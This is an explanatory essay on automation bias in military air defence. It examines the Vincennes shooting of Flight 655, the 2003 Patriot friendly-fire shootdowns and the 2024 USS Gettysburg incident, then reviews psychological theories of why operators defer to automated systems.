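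The 1993 U.S. Naval Institute article, which was sharply critical of Rogers, objected that Fogarty gave no opinion on whether the operators were telling the truth. It noted that at least four people in the combat information centre testified that the airliner took off to the north-east, when it had taken off to the south-west. Honest confusion could explain such errors, but they are still a reason not to base a detailed psychological account on the same witnesses' memories.

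The testimony of Rogers's air-defence adviser is firmer evidence, because he was describing his own reasoning and it reflected badly on him. He told the U.S. Department of Defense investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", which is why he never checked the reported descent against his own display. Crist sharply criticized him, an experienced officer, for relying on one or two petty officers and his own preconceptions even though the reports were being shouted.

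Rogers trusted the adviser in the same way. The adviser had served on the Vincennes for five years, and Rogers testified that his confidence in the man "confirmed to me that the aircraft was, in fact, a threat". The coordinator's false altitude therefore reached the captain through the adviser, and neither man compared it with the machine's figure.

Admiral Crowe defended them by arguing that nobody can double-check every report in combat, so commanders have to rely on their teams. That is true of most reports, but Crowe also wrote in the same endorsement that the adviser or the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator should confirm important ones, such as a descent, particularly when they change how the situation looks just as the captain is about to fire. Checking the reported descent would have required reading only one number from a console.

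### Did the crew reject a correct computer?

If the officers believed people over a correct display, the case might illustrate algorithm aversion instead of automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) use it that way in *What is Human in Judgment*, where they introduce an experiment with West Point cadets. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output in favour of their own wrong judgement. They cite an earlier publication with Kahn as lead author.

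Their first statement conflicts with Crowe's endorsement, in which he wrote that Aegis could not identify aircraft types. The closest the system's data came to an identification was the Mode III code, 6760, which was consistent with an airliner. But Fogarty called Mode III the least reliable basis for a decision because every aircraft can transmit it. Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject. The only aircraft type displayed was the incorrect one that the operator had typed.

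One can defend the narrower claim that Aegis measured the altitude correctly and the officers acted on a human report that contradicted it. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a decision to overrule the computer, but it looks more like a failure to read it. The adviser's remark about data sounds like a preference for people over machines, but he never looked at his display, so he could not have been rejecting what it showed. Nothing in his testimony suggests that he thought it unreliable. The coordinator did have the figures in front of him, but he presumably believed that he was reporting them.

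### Displays, software and organisation

That failure may owe something to the equipment. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), by Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, attributes the shooting to displays that were too complex for their operators. Crowe concluded in his endorsement that Aegis "performed as designed", but he also asked for changes to the design, which gives her view some support. He had visited a mock-up of the system with the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci. They thought that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and that the vital data belonged on the large screens, so that officers would not have to keep shifting their attention between displays.

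Altitude was the obvious example. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer reading the text display had to remember an earlier altitude and compare it with the current one, possibly while following a gun battle and talking on the radio. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending". With either change, Rogers and his adviser could have seen the contradiction without looking for it. A range gate that followed the selected aircraft would probably have prevented the Mode II mistake. But better displays might not have stopped the coordinator from calling out a descent, since the correct altitude was already on his console.

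In *Machine Failing* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that accidents such as this one stem partly from the way armed forces buy and develop software, with too little feedback from the people who will operate it. Parts of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation fit his argument. Crowe described 3 July as one of the Navy's first experiences of Aegis in battle. Fogarty noted that the Navy's weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target, and that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean. The Vincennes was using them within 50 miles of an airport. But because Fogarty was investigating the shooting rather than procurement, his findings cannot establish that earlier trials with operators would have exposed the flaws, or that the Navy would have corrected them.

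Gene Rochlin, who studied organisations that run hazardous technology, objected to choosing between human and machine as the cause. In *Trapped in the Net* (1997), he treated the crew, consoles and procedures as a single system, and argued that a verdict of human error diverted attention from how that system worked. Fogarty's own findings support this. Under Rogers's arrangement for the Gulf, the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator did little more than operate a console. Rogers's adviser had to report to Admiral Less by radio, so he was less able to assess the aircraft himself. The tactical information coordinator thought the anti-air warfare coordinator weak and inexperienced and began to lead in his place, so the others accepted the reports he gave them. Crist concluded that the arrangement had "in effect denied a double check" on what the operators were saying.

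These facts better explain why nobody corrected the errors than why the errors arose. They also don't excuse the captain, because Rogers chose the arrangement. The U.S. Naval Institute article adds that he had steamed into the fight at top speed for 30 minutes. It argues that the senior officers who excused him because he had so little time never discussed his part in creating the shortage.

### The silence of the USS Sides

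The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles east of the Vincennes. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, had joined the ship five weeks earlier. A data link gave him virtually the same picture Rogers had, but he reached a different conclusion. His fullest account is in the U.S. Naval Institute article, whose author interviewed him in 1992.

When the Vincennes labelled the aircraft an F-14, Carlson asked his crew whether it was emitting any radar signals, and they said no. It was not answering the radio either. He ordered them to point a missile-guidance radar at it, the usual warning to Iranian military aircraft. They normally turned for home, but this one kept coming. Carlson looked at the console again, saw that the aircraft was slow and climbing, and told his tactical action officer that it was not a threat. When the officer looked puzzled, Carlson explained that the aircraft was well within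 range of their missiles and that no F-14 had ever attacked a surface ship. He then turned his attention to the Iranian P-3.

Carlson then heard Rogers announce over the radio that he would fire at 20 miles. He asked the people around him what Rogers was doing and went through the evidence again. The aircraft was now at about 7,000 feet and still climbing. Carlson began to wonder whether he was the one misreading the evidence. Rogers had an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard, and Carlson remembered thinking, "He must know something I don't know." He was still trying to work out where he had gone wrong when the Vincennes fired.

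Some of Carlson's own crew had worked out that the aircraft was an airliner. According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, one man read a Mode III code in the 6700s and judged that it was a flight carrying hajj pilgrims. He and a colleague remembered telling the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. An observer described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. Fogarty's timeline places the identification at 06:51, about three minutes before the launch, but the Naval Institute article places the two almost at the same time. Carlson learned of the identification only afterwards.

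In Cox's simpler account, Carlson assessed the aircraft to be a civilian airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes's radar gave a better picture. Neither the investigation nor Carlson's own account supports the claim that he thought it was an airliner. He judged the aircraft harmless, but one of his reasons was about what F-14s do, so he had not ruled out that it was an F-14.

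Carlson's reason for keeping quiet also varies between accounts. He first wrote about it in the September 1989 issue of *Proceedings*, the Naval Institute's magazine. In the passages quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he said that he had wondered aloud in disbelief but "did not think to push for a reevaluation of IFF", which describes an oversight rather than deference. The thought about Aegis and the intelligence team comes from the later interview. It is still credible, because in that interview he also accepted some responsibility for the disaster, though he had no need to. He believed that if he had questioned the label, and if his crew had come forward with the code, he might have gone back to Rogers and told him he had an airliner.

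Carlson also wrote in 1989 that officers had nicknamed the Vincennes "Robo Cruiser", and he guessed that its crew wanted to prove what Aegis could do. He had watched Rogers handle a confrontation with an Iranian frigate on 2 June, in his view so aggressively that the previous captain of the Sides protested. Pride in a weapon might make a crew more willing to fight, but that is different from believing its readings.

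### Applying the contrary-evidence condition

The table shows whether each person who contributed to the shooting, or might have prevented it, followed an automated system against available evidence.

| Person and act | What he relied on | Contrary evidence within reach | Automation bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification supervisor announces a possible F-14 | Mode II reply on the separate IFF box | No Mode II reply matched to the aircraft; the airline timetable | Possibly |
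| Tactical information coordinator keeps the F-14 label | The supervisor's announcement | His own query, which returned only Mode III | Doubtful |
| Tactical information coordinator reports a descent | Unknown | Rising altitude on his display | No |
| Adviser passes on the descent | The coordinator's reports | Rising altitude on his display | No |
| Rogers fires | The adviser's reports | His own text display; an officer's warning that it might be an airliner | No |
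| Less agrees to the engagement | The Vincennes's reports; confidence in Rogers and Aegis | None, as he had no usable data link | No, but possibly overtrust |
| Carlson stays silent | His belief that Rogers had better information | His own radar and his crew's reading of the code | No, but possibly overtrust |

The identification supervisor is the only person who plausibly trusted the machine too much, and the case against him is weaker than it first appears. The text display for a selected aircraft listed the IFF modes that the computer had received from it, so he could have seen that Mode II was missing. But replies on the separate box did not always reach that display, so a missing entry proved little. A Mode III reply did not rule out a fighter either, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used both modes. Crowe wrote that the sensors gave no clear indication that the aircraft was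 not an F-14. The timetable was better evidence, but the supervisor missed the flight's entry when he checked it. He made a commission error by acting on a misleading reading, which misled him partly because he had not moved the range gate. It is uncertain whether he also trusted the machine too much.

The evidence against an attack grew stronger as the aircraft approached. It climbed steadily and emitted no detectable radar signals. Fogarty reported that Iranian F-14s flew at 350 to 400 knots on patrol and 500 to 550 knots when intercepting other aircraft, while the airliner stayed below 400. All of this was consistent with a fighter on patrol but counted against an attack. The tactical information coordinator came closest to following the Mode II reading despite contrary evidence, but he was relying on a colleague's announcement, not on a machine.

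Trust in Aegis itself is easier to find among officers who were not on board. Fogarty listed confidence in the system's capability among Less's reasons for agreeing to the engagement, and Carlson credited the cruiser's crew with knowledge they did not have. Neither Less nor Carlson was following an automated recommendation. Both seem to have assumed that the crew of a ship with such advanced equipment would know what they were shooting at, although the equipment could not identify the aircraft.

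Some of these judgements will stay provisional, because the tapes recorded which buttons the operators pressed but not where they looked. An officer who saw the correct altitude and disbelieved it would have left the same record as one who misread it or never looked at it. Testimony is a poor substitute, because several operators remembered the airliner's civilian code as 6675, and the ship's written account gave the same number, but the system held 6760 for the whole flight. Fogarty attributed the discrepancy to imperfect recall. The operators may have picked up the wrong number from one another, so their agreement about other details carries less weight.

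No investigator could rerun the morning without the Mode II reading or the false report of a descent to see whether Rogers would still have fired. The crew of the Sides are the closest thing to a comparison group, but they were not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for them. The three senior officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed about what had mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it settled the issue, and he denied that the Mode II mistake was critical, because an attacker could transmit a civilian code or none at all, as Iranian F-4s had done on 18 April. He argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained an "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted no differently.

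## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system, uses a computer to classify the objects its radar detects. It can label an object as a ballistic missile or as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, two false classifications led Patriot units to shoot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. These cases look more like automation bias than the loss of Flight 655 does, because the Patriot operators acted on a computer's conclusion, while the crew of the Vincennes had to work out for themselves what kind of aircraft they were tracking. Whether the shootdowns meet the definition depends on what else the operators could have known.

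In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer picks out threats but fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot units in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

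### The Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, just after it had begun its descent, killing the pilot and navigator. The main public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The Board worked alongside US Army investigators and had witness statements from both countries.

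The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They queried the track by IFF and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they launched.

The computer had classified the Tornado partly by its flight profile. The computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that an aircraft descending towards its own base could meet them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

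The lack of an IFF reply was another criterion. Before the engines started, ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode IV transponder, which sends an encrypted military code, and the navigator had checked the switches at the appropriate times. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures gave the crew no warning. The Board concluded that a Mode IV reply would have prevented the classification. All coalition aircraft also used Mode I, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode I codes into the Patriot battery's equipment.

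The crew's IFF query was not an independent check, because the computer had already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile. Another query to the same faulty transponder could only produce the same result.

A view of the wider airspace might have helped the crew more. The Board thought it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. But the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The Board suspected that the poor communications also explained the missing Mode I codes.

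The Board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had focused on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. The Board listed eight contributory factors, including doctrine and training, the rules of engagement, and the procedures for returning aircraft. The planners of those procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The Board found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules.

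### How long the crew had, and who fired

According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied both shootdowns for the Army, gives the time as "less than 10 seconds" in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it.

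Neither source defines when its interval began or ended. Both figures could be right if the minute began when the symbol appeared and the ten seconds began at some later prompt. If they describe the same interval, the minute has better support because it comes from a formal inquiry into this event. Hawley mentioned the ten seconds in passing, to illustrate how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, and the computer had not classified the Tornado as a ballistic missile. In a minute the crew might have called the neighbouring battery to check, but in ten seconds they could have done little except accept or refuse what the display showed.

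Sources also disagree about whether a person or the computer launched the missiles. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic", and Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traced both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. But the Ministry of Defence said that the crew launched the missile at the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues, in a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement.

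These accounts are consistent if a crew member fired at the Tornado and the computer fired at the F/A-18. Kahn and colleagues did not specify which incidents they meant, but Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft only twice, and in Hawley's detailed account of the F/A-18 the batteries were in automatic mode. The ministry's remark about what would have happened if the crew had delayed firing suggests that the crew fired deliberately. The ministry's wording is not conclusive, though, since people might loosely say that a crew launched a missile they only failed to stop.

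### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, they had units put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

The F/A-18 was shot down under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. At the battalion's command post, the tactical director, who supervised the batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thought that the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the heat of the moment.

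The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker for the final approach. Hawley later explained that the seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing, and locked on to the F/A-18, which was "in the wrong place at the wrong time". The Defense Science Board, and Hawley himself in a 2007 report, had earlier written that the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. Hawley's later, more detailed account implies a different remedy, because narrower classification criteria might stop a computer from mistaking a jet for a missile but would not necessarily remove a false track that already looked like a missile.

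The standby rule was supposed to give a person the final decision. But because automatic mode stayed on, the director's order to get ready caused the system to fire, so the director made the final decision without realising it.

An Army board of inquiry found that the director had enough evidence after the launch to terminate the engagement, and recommended that a general reprimand him for not doing so. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He thought the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. The Army classified its inquiry reports, so outsiders cannot weigh the board's evidence.

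The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley pointed out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask for it. The order in effect took Patriot out of the war, but no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. Patriot units engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights), more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. When friendly aircraft outnumber missiles by that much, a computer can identify almost every friendly aircraft correctly and a large share of its alarms can still be false.

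Suppose the Patriot system recognised all nine real missiles but wrongly classified one friendly flight in every 10,000 as a missile, a rate chosen for illustration.

- False alarms: 41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1
- Real alarms: 9
- Share of alarms that are false: 4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) = 0.31, or 31 per cent

Nearly a third of the alarms would be false, even though the computer would be right about 99.99 per cent of friendly flights. An operator who had heard only the 99.99 per cent figure would see little reason to hesitate. The share of false alarms depends heavily on the assumed rate.

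| Assumed rate of false classification | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 flights | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 20,500 flights | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 flights | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 flights | 41 | 9 | 82% |

A false-alarm rate of one in 20,500 would produce the two wrong engagements that occurred, but the true rate was higher if crews dismissed other false alarms without firing. US units made 11 engagements in all, so 18 per cent were against friendly aircraft. Hawley gave this figure as the reason the Army asked for his study.

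Counting flights also makes the computer's task look easier than it was. About 60 Patriot units were in the field, and several could track the same aircraft repeatedly, so the Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, four false alarms would amount to one error per 500,000 observations, and engineers would struggle to make any classifier that reliable.

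The number of enemy missiles matters just as much. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, with the rest of the example unchanged, there would still have been about four false alarms, but they would have made up less than half of one per cent of all alarms, so trusting the system would have been sensible. The Board similarly concluded that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war in Iraq.

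For the crew that shot down the Tornado, the odds were probably worse than any of these figures suggest. The nine real missiles were all ballistic, but the crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile. Of the 11 US engagements, only the one that destroyed the Tornado was against a supposed anti-radiation missile. The crew's odds depended on how many friendly flights looked like anti-radiation missiles and how many such missiles Iraq fired at Patriot units, which may have been none. Nobody could have known that second number early in the war, but planners could have estimated it from what they knew of Iraq's weapons. The RAF Board thought the classification criteria should have reflected that knowledge.

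The lack of an IFF reply was also weaker evidence of a hostile target than it seemed, because friendly transponders could fail to answer. The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV IFF "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

A crew should not ignore an alarm that has a one-in-three chance of being false, because a real missile could kill them or the troops they are protecting. If they have no way to find out more, firing may still be the better choice. The calculation supports using any available time to check the alarm, and giving crews other information to compare it with.

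### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned the Army about its automatic mode more than a decade before the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* he recalled one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the logic for that mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational US ballistic missile defence system. Safeguard was designed for nuclear war, in which the United States would accept very high risks, and it would have operated at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, in more cluttered airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley called Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

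When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting Iraq's Scud missiles was too fast and complex for direct human control. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army came away "very full of itself" about Patriot, then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known problems of automation and urged caution, but he "got nowhere".

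In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked for a study of the shootdowns. He worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation", and described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

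Hawley's 2007 report placed the operators at the end of a long chain of causes. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and operators' training and procedures did not cover it. The air defence branch encouraged crews to trust the system without question. Training relied on "rote drills", and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry had called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". In his 2017 account, Hawley also criticised procurement, much as Ding does, because the Army did most of its testing when the design was nearly complete and changes were difficult.

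Hawley had a personal reason to favor this explanation, because the shootdowns supported his own earlier warning. His evidence is also about Patriot crews in general. Vane had not asked for another reconstruction of the two incidents, so the report explains why crews were likely to believe a false alarm but does not show what any particular operator saw or thought.

Later tests support the general claim. When the Army tried out new software meant to fix the faults of 2003, Hawley's team found that crews still shot down friendly aircraft far too often in the test. In 2017 he reported that such errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. These errors involved other crews and newer software, so bad luck alone does not explain the two wartime cases. But Hawley also said the Army had prepared the crews badly for the first of these tests,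 which makes it hard to separate the effect of trusting the machine from lack of skill.

### Did the operators show automation bias?

Hawley's report names automation bias, which it defines as "unwarranted over-reliance on automation", as the operators' error, although he warned against blaming them too much. His definition does not require that the operators had evidence that the machine was wrong. Under a definition that did, the case against the crew that shot down the Tornado would be weak. The symbol on the display, the flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply all suggested a missile, and the crew had no data link that might have shown a friendly aircraft. They made a commission error, but nothing in the Ministry of Defence summary suggests that they disregarded a contrary reading.

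The aircraft's path was about to change, and an operator who knew that Patriot misclassified aircraft might have used part of the minute to watch it and seen evidence against the classification. But this crew had learned to engage early, and waiting would have used up time they needed to stop a real missile. Jovchevski and colleagues ask whether someone with the expertise the role requires could have recognised the machine's error. The Army required too little expertise for this crew to have much chance of recognising it.

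It is less clear whether the tactical director showed automation bias. He believed the false track enough to ready the launchers, but he did not mean to fire. Until the launch, his mistake was about what the system would do next, which is different from trusting a wrong recommendation. If the Army board was right that he then had enough evidence to stop the engagement, his failure to do so may have been automation bias, or it may have been confusion, since he had not expected a launch.

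The Army and the Pentagon had more of the contrary evidence, including test results showing misclassification, exercises in which IFF performed badly, and Hawley's paper. The commanders' error was overtrust, because they told crews to trust the system more than its record justified. No one could have used this evidence to identify a particular symbol as a Tornado, so it does not make the error automation bias in the strict sense.

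McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* (2013), analyses the loss of the Tornado using a method developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety. Like Rochlin, McCarthy criticises investigations that stop once they have found an operator to blame. The RAF inquiry did not stop there, but a later writer who attributes the loss to the Patriot crew's automation bias would be making the same mistake in psychological terms.

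### More control for the operators

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement in and control over Patriot's decisions, which would require new software, displays and training. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) quotes two passages from the Board's classified report that go further. One recommends moving Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, and the other calls for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

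But people were already in the loop. A crew member probably fired at the Tornado, and an officer's order set off the launch at the F/A-18. Hawley and colleagues tried to address this by defining control more strictly. Under their definition of "positive human control", a decision to fire must come from conscious problem solving, not "uncritical acquiescence" to the system's recommendation. The military had long required positive human control without defining it clearly, and Hawley later wrote that officials treated "a warm body" at the console as enough.

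A better definition does not make the job easier, because people are bad at watching for rare errors in a machine that is usually right. Hawley came to believe that expecting people to supervise complex automation reliably was, in many respects, unreasonable. He also accepted that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who tried to control each engagement. The Board expected future wars to be harder than the one in Iraq, with crews facing missiles and aircraft at the same time. Crews in such a war would need automation more and have less time to question it.

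The Board's other recommendations may matter more, because more control over the launch would still have left the crew looking at the same misleading symbol. The Board wanted the Pentagon to fix Mode IV, create safe corridors for returning aircraft and improve data sharing between air-defence systems. Any of these could have given the crew evidence that the Tornado was friendly.

The Army made some of these changes. In 2006 it tested a fire coordination centre at battalion level, intended to take firing decisions away from the "two people inside a van" who ran each battery's engagements. By 2017 it had added oversight of firing decisions, and instructors were using incidents like those of 2003 in lessons and teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. But the Army had not made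 training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis to argue that organisations can make automation bias more likely through their rules and training. Operators of both systems can choose semi-automatic or automatic engagement, and can identify tracks by hand or leave that to the computer.

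Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles left little time for decisions. The Navy preferred human judgement. It assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, and a 1991 training manual warned that IFF equipment might not be working properly.

However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of organisation. Ballistic missiles demand faster reactions than aircraft, so the difference in practice may owe more to the targets than to the culture of each service. Kahn and colleagues also have only a handful of accidents to compare, and no figures for how often crews in either service caught the computer's mistakes. The Navy's advice was not entirely different either. Under the same manual, sailors who were short of time and could not get the correct IFF reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy", which is much the same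 assumption that the crew that shot down the Tornado made.

A more recent accident also casts doubt on whether the Navy's approach reliably produces sceptical crews. On 22 December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking ships in the area. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew of two ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed.

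The crew appear to have trusted incorrect information from the ship's systems rather than overridden correct information. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which drew on the Navy's investigation, the ship had the jets marked as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16, the data network connecting ships and aircraft, were working. Both had been failing for weeks, but the sailors on duty did not know that IFF was out of order, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators also criticized the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

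Unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, the Gettysburg's crew seem to have had evidence against their belief that the jets were missiles. The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire wrong given "the totality of information available" to him. This makes automation bias a plausible explanation, but not an established one. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" for the captain and poor cohesion in the strike group, and does not mention over-reliance on technology. The Navy redacted much of the full report, and the public accounts do not establish whether the computer or a sailor first identified the jets as missiles.

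## Theories of why operators defer to machines

Hawley attributed the Patriot crews' deference largely to Army training that taught them to trust their system. Training cannot be the whole explanation, because people also defer to machines they have good reason to doubt. Students in Skitka's flight task followed an average of 3.92 of the automated aid's six wrong instructions, even though they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were completely reliable.

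Psychologists have offered four main explanations. Operators may use the machine's output as a shortcut, have too little attention to check it, believe the machine is better than it is, or feel that it has taken over part of their responsibility. More than one explanation could apply to the same operator. The explanations differ most on how the operator treats evidence against the machine.

### A short cut in place of a search

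In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made the short-cut explanation part of their definition of the term. It rests on the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, that people use as little mental effort on a decision as they can. To diagnose an engine fault unaided, a pilot has to read several gauges, compare them with their normal values and work out which fault would produce that pattern. A message naming the faulty engine replaces that work and is usually right. A blank warning panel can likewise replace a scan of the gauges, which is how the short cut leads to omission errors. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and her co-authors wrote in 2000 that the bias came from limits on how people process information rather than from any particular belief in the authority of computers.

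If this is right, people who follow a wrong recommendation have mostly not looked at the evidence against it, and would use that evidence if they could see it without effort. Skitka designed her written scenarios to test this. She contrasted "short-circuited analysis", in which people stop looking once the computer answers, with "discounting", in which they see the other evidence but give it less weight. The students saw the gauge reading too, so only discounting could have made them favour the computer. On average, they did not favour it. Skitka concluded that omission and commission errors are both failures of vigilance.

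In the aircraft scenario, the average combined two clusters of students' scores, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges, so some people may discount one of the sources after all. Unlike these students, operators seldom know exactly how reliable each source is, and one who overestimated the computer might discount a gauge as a result.

The scenarios also suggested another explanation for commission errors, one that has nothing to do with machines. In stories about a car and a nuclear power station, either the computer or the gauges indicated a problem that called for action, while the other indicated that all was well. Students tended to follow whichever source called for action. Automated aids usually recommend doing something, and a normal gauge implies doing nothing, so some apparent deference to machines may be a preference for acting. This preference disappeared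 when stopping the car meant pulling over in a dangerous neighbourhood rather than a safe one. It also cannot explain omission errors, in which the operator does nothing.

One result is some evidence against the idea that people use an aid to save effort. Students with the aid found the flight task as difficult as students without it did, and reported trying as hard. They were also no better at keeping a symbol on a moving target, the part of the task that demanded most of their attention. If the aid had saved them much work, they might have done better at this. However, the questions about effort covered whether students had tried to improve their tracking and respond faster, not how hard they had worked to check the aid.

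### Attention, reliability and workload

In a 2010 review of the research, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how operators divide their attention. An operator with several things to watch must decide how often to look at each, and checking the data behind an aid's recommendation helps only when the recommendation is wrong.

Suppose each check takes ten seconds and always reveals an error if there is one. An operator whose aid errs once in 20 recommendations finds an error for every 200 seconds spent checking. If the aid errs once in 1,000, finding an error takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Checking should therefore fall as the aid becomes more reliable. It should also fall as workload rises, because each check takes ten seconds away from another task.

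This explanation resembles the short cut, but it predicts different behaviour when operators have spare time. People who are avoiding effort will skip the check even when they have nothing else to do, while people whose attention is elsewhere should start checking again once the other work stops. It can also account for operators who look at a gauge without taking in the reading because they are thinking about something else. Parasuraman and Manzey acknowledged that there was little evidence on whether people who make these errors weigh the contrary information wrongly or neglect it.

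Jovchevski and colleagues report that the same researchers also found the bias to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the operator's own analysis. The bias is also stronger when the aid doesn't indicate how confident it is in each case. This second finding would make sense if attention is scarce, because operators can then check only a few recommendations and need to know which ones are doubtful.

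Workload is not a necessary condition, however. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as interpreting electrocardiograms or looking for cancer in scans. A single task can still have many parts, so this does not refute the attention account, but competition between separate tasks cannot be the only cause. Time pressure did not make Rosbach's pathology experts abandon correct estimates for wrong advice more often, though their estimates were further off when they did. This is weak evidence about the attention account because these experts had already examined the tissue.

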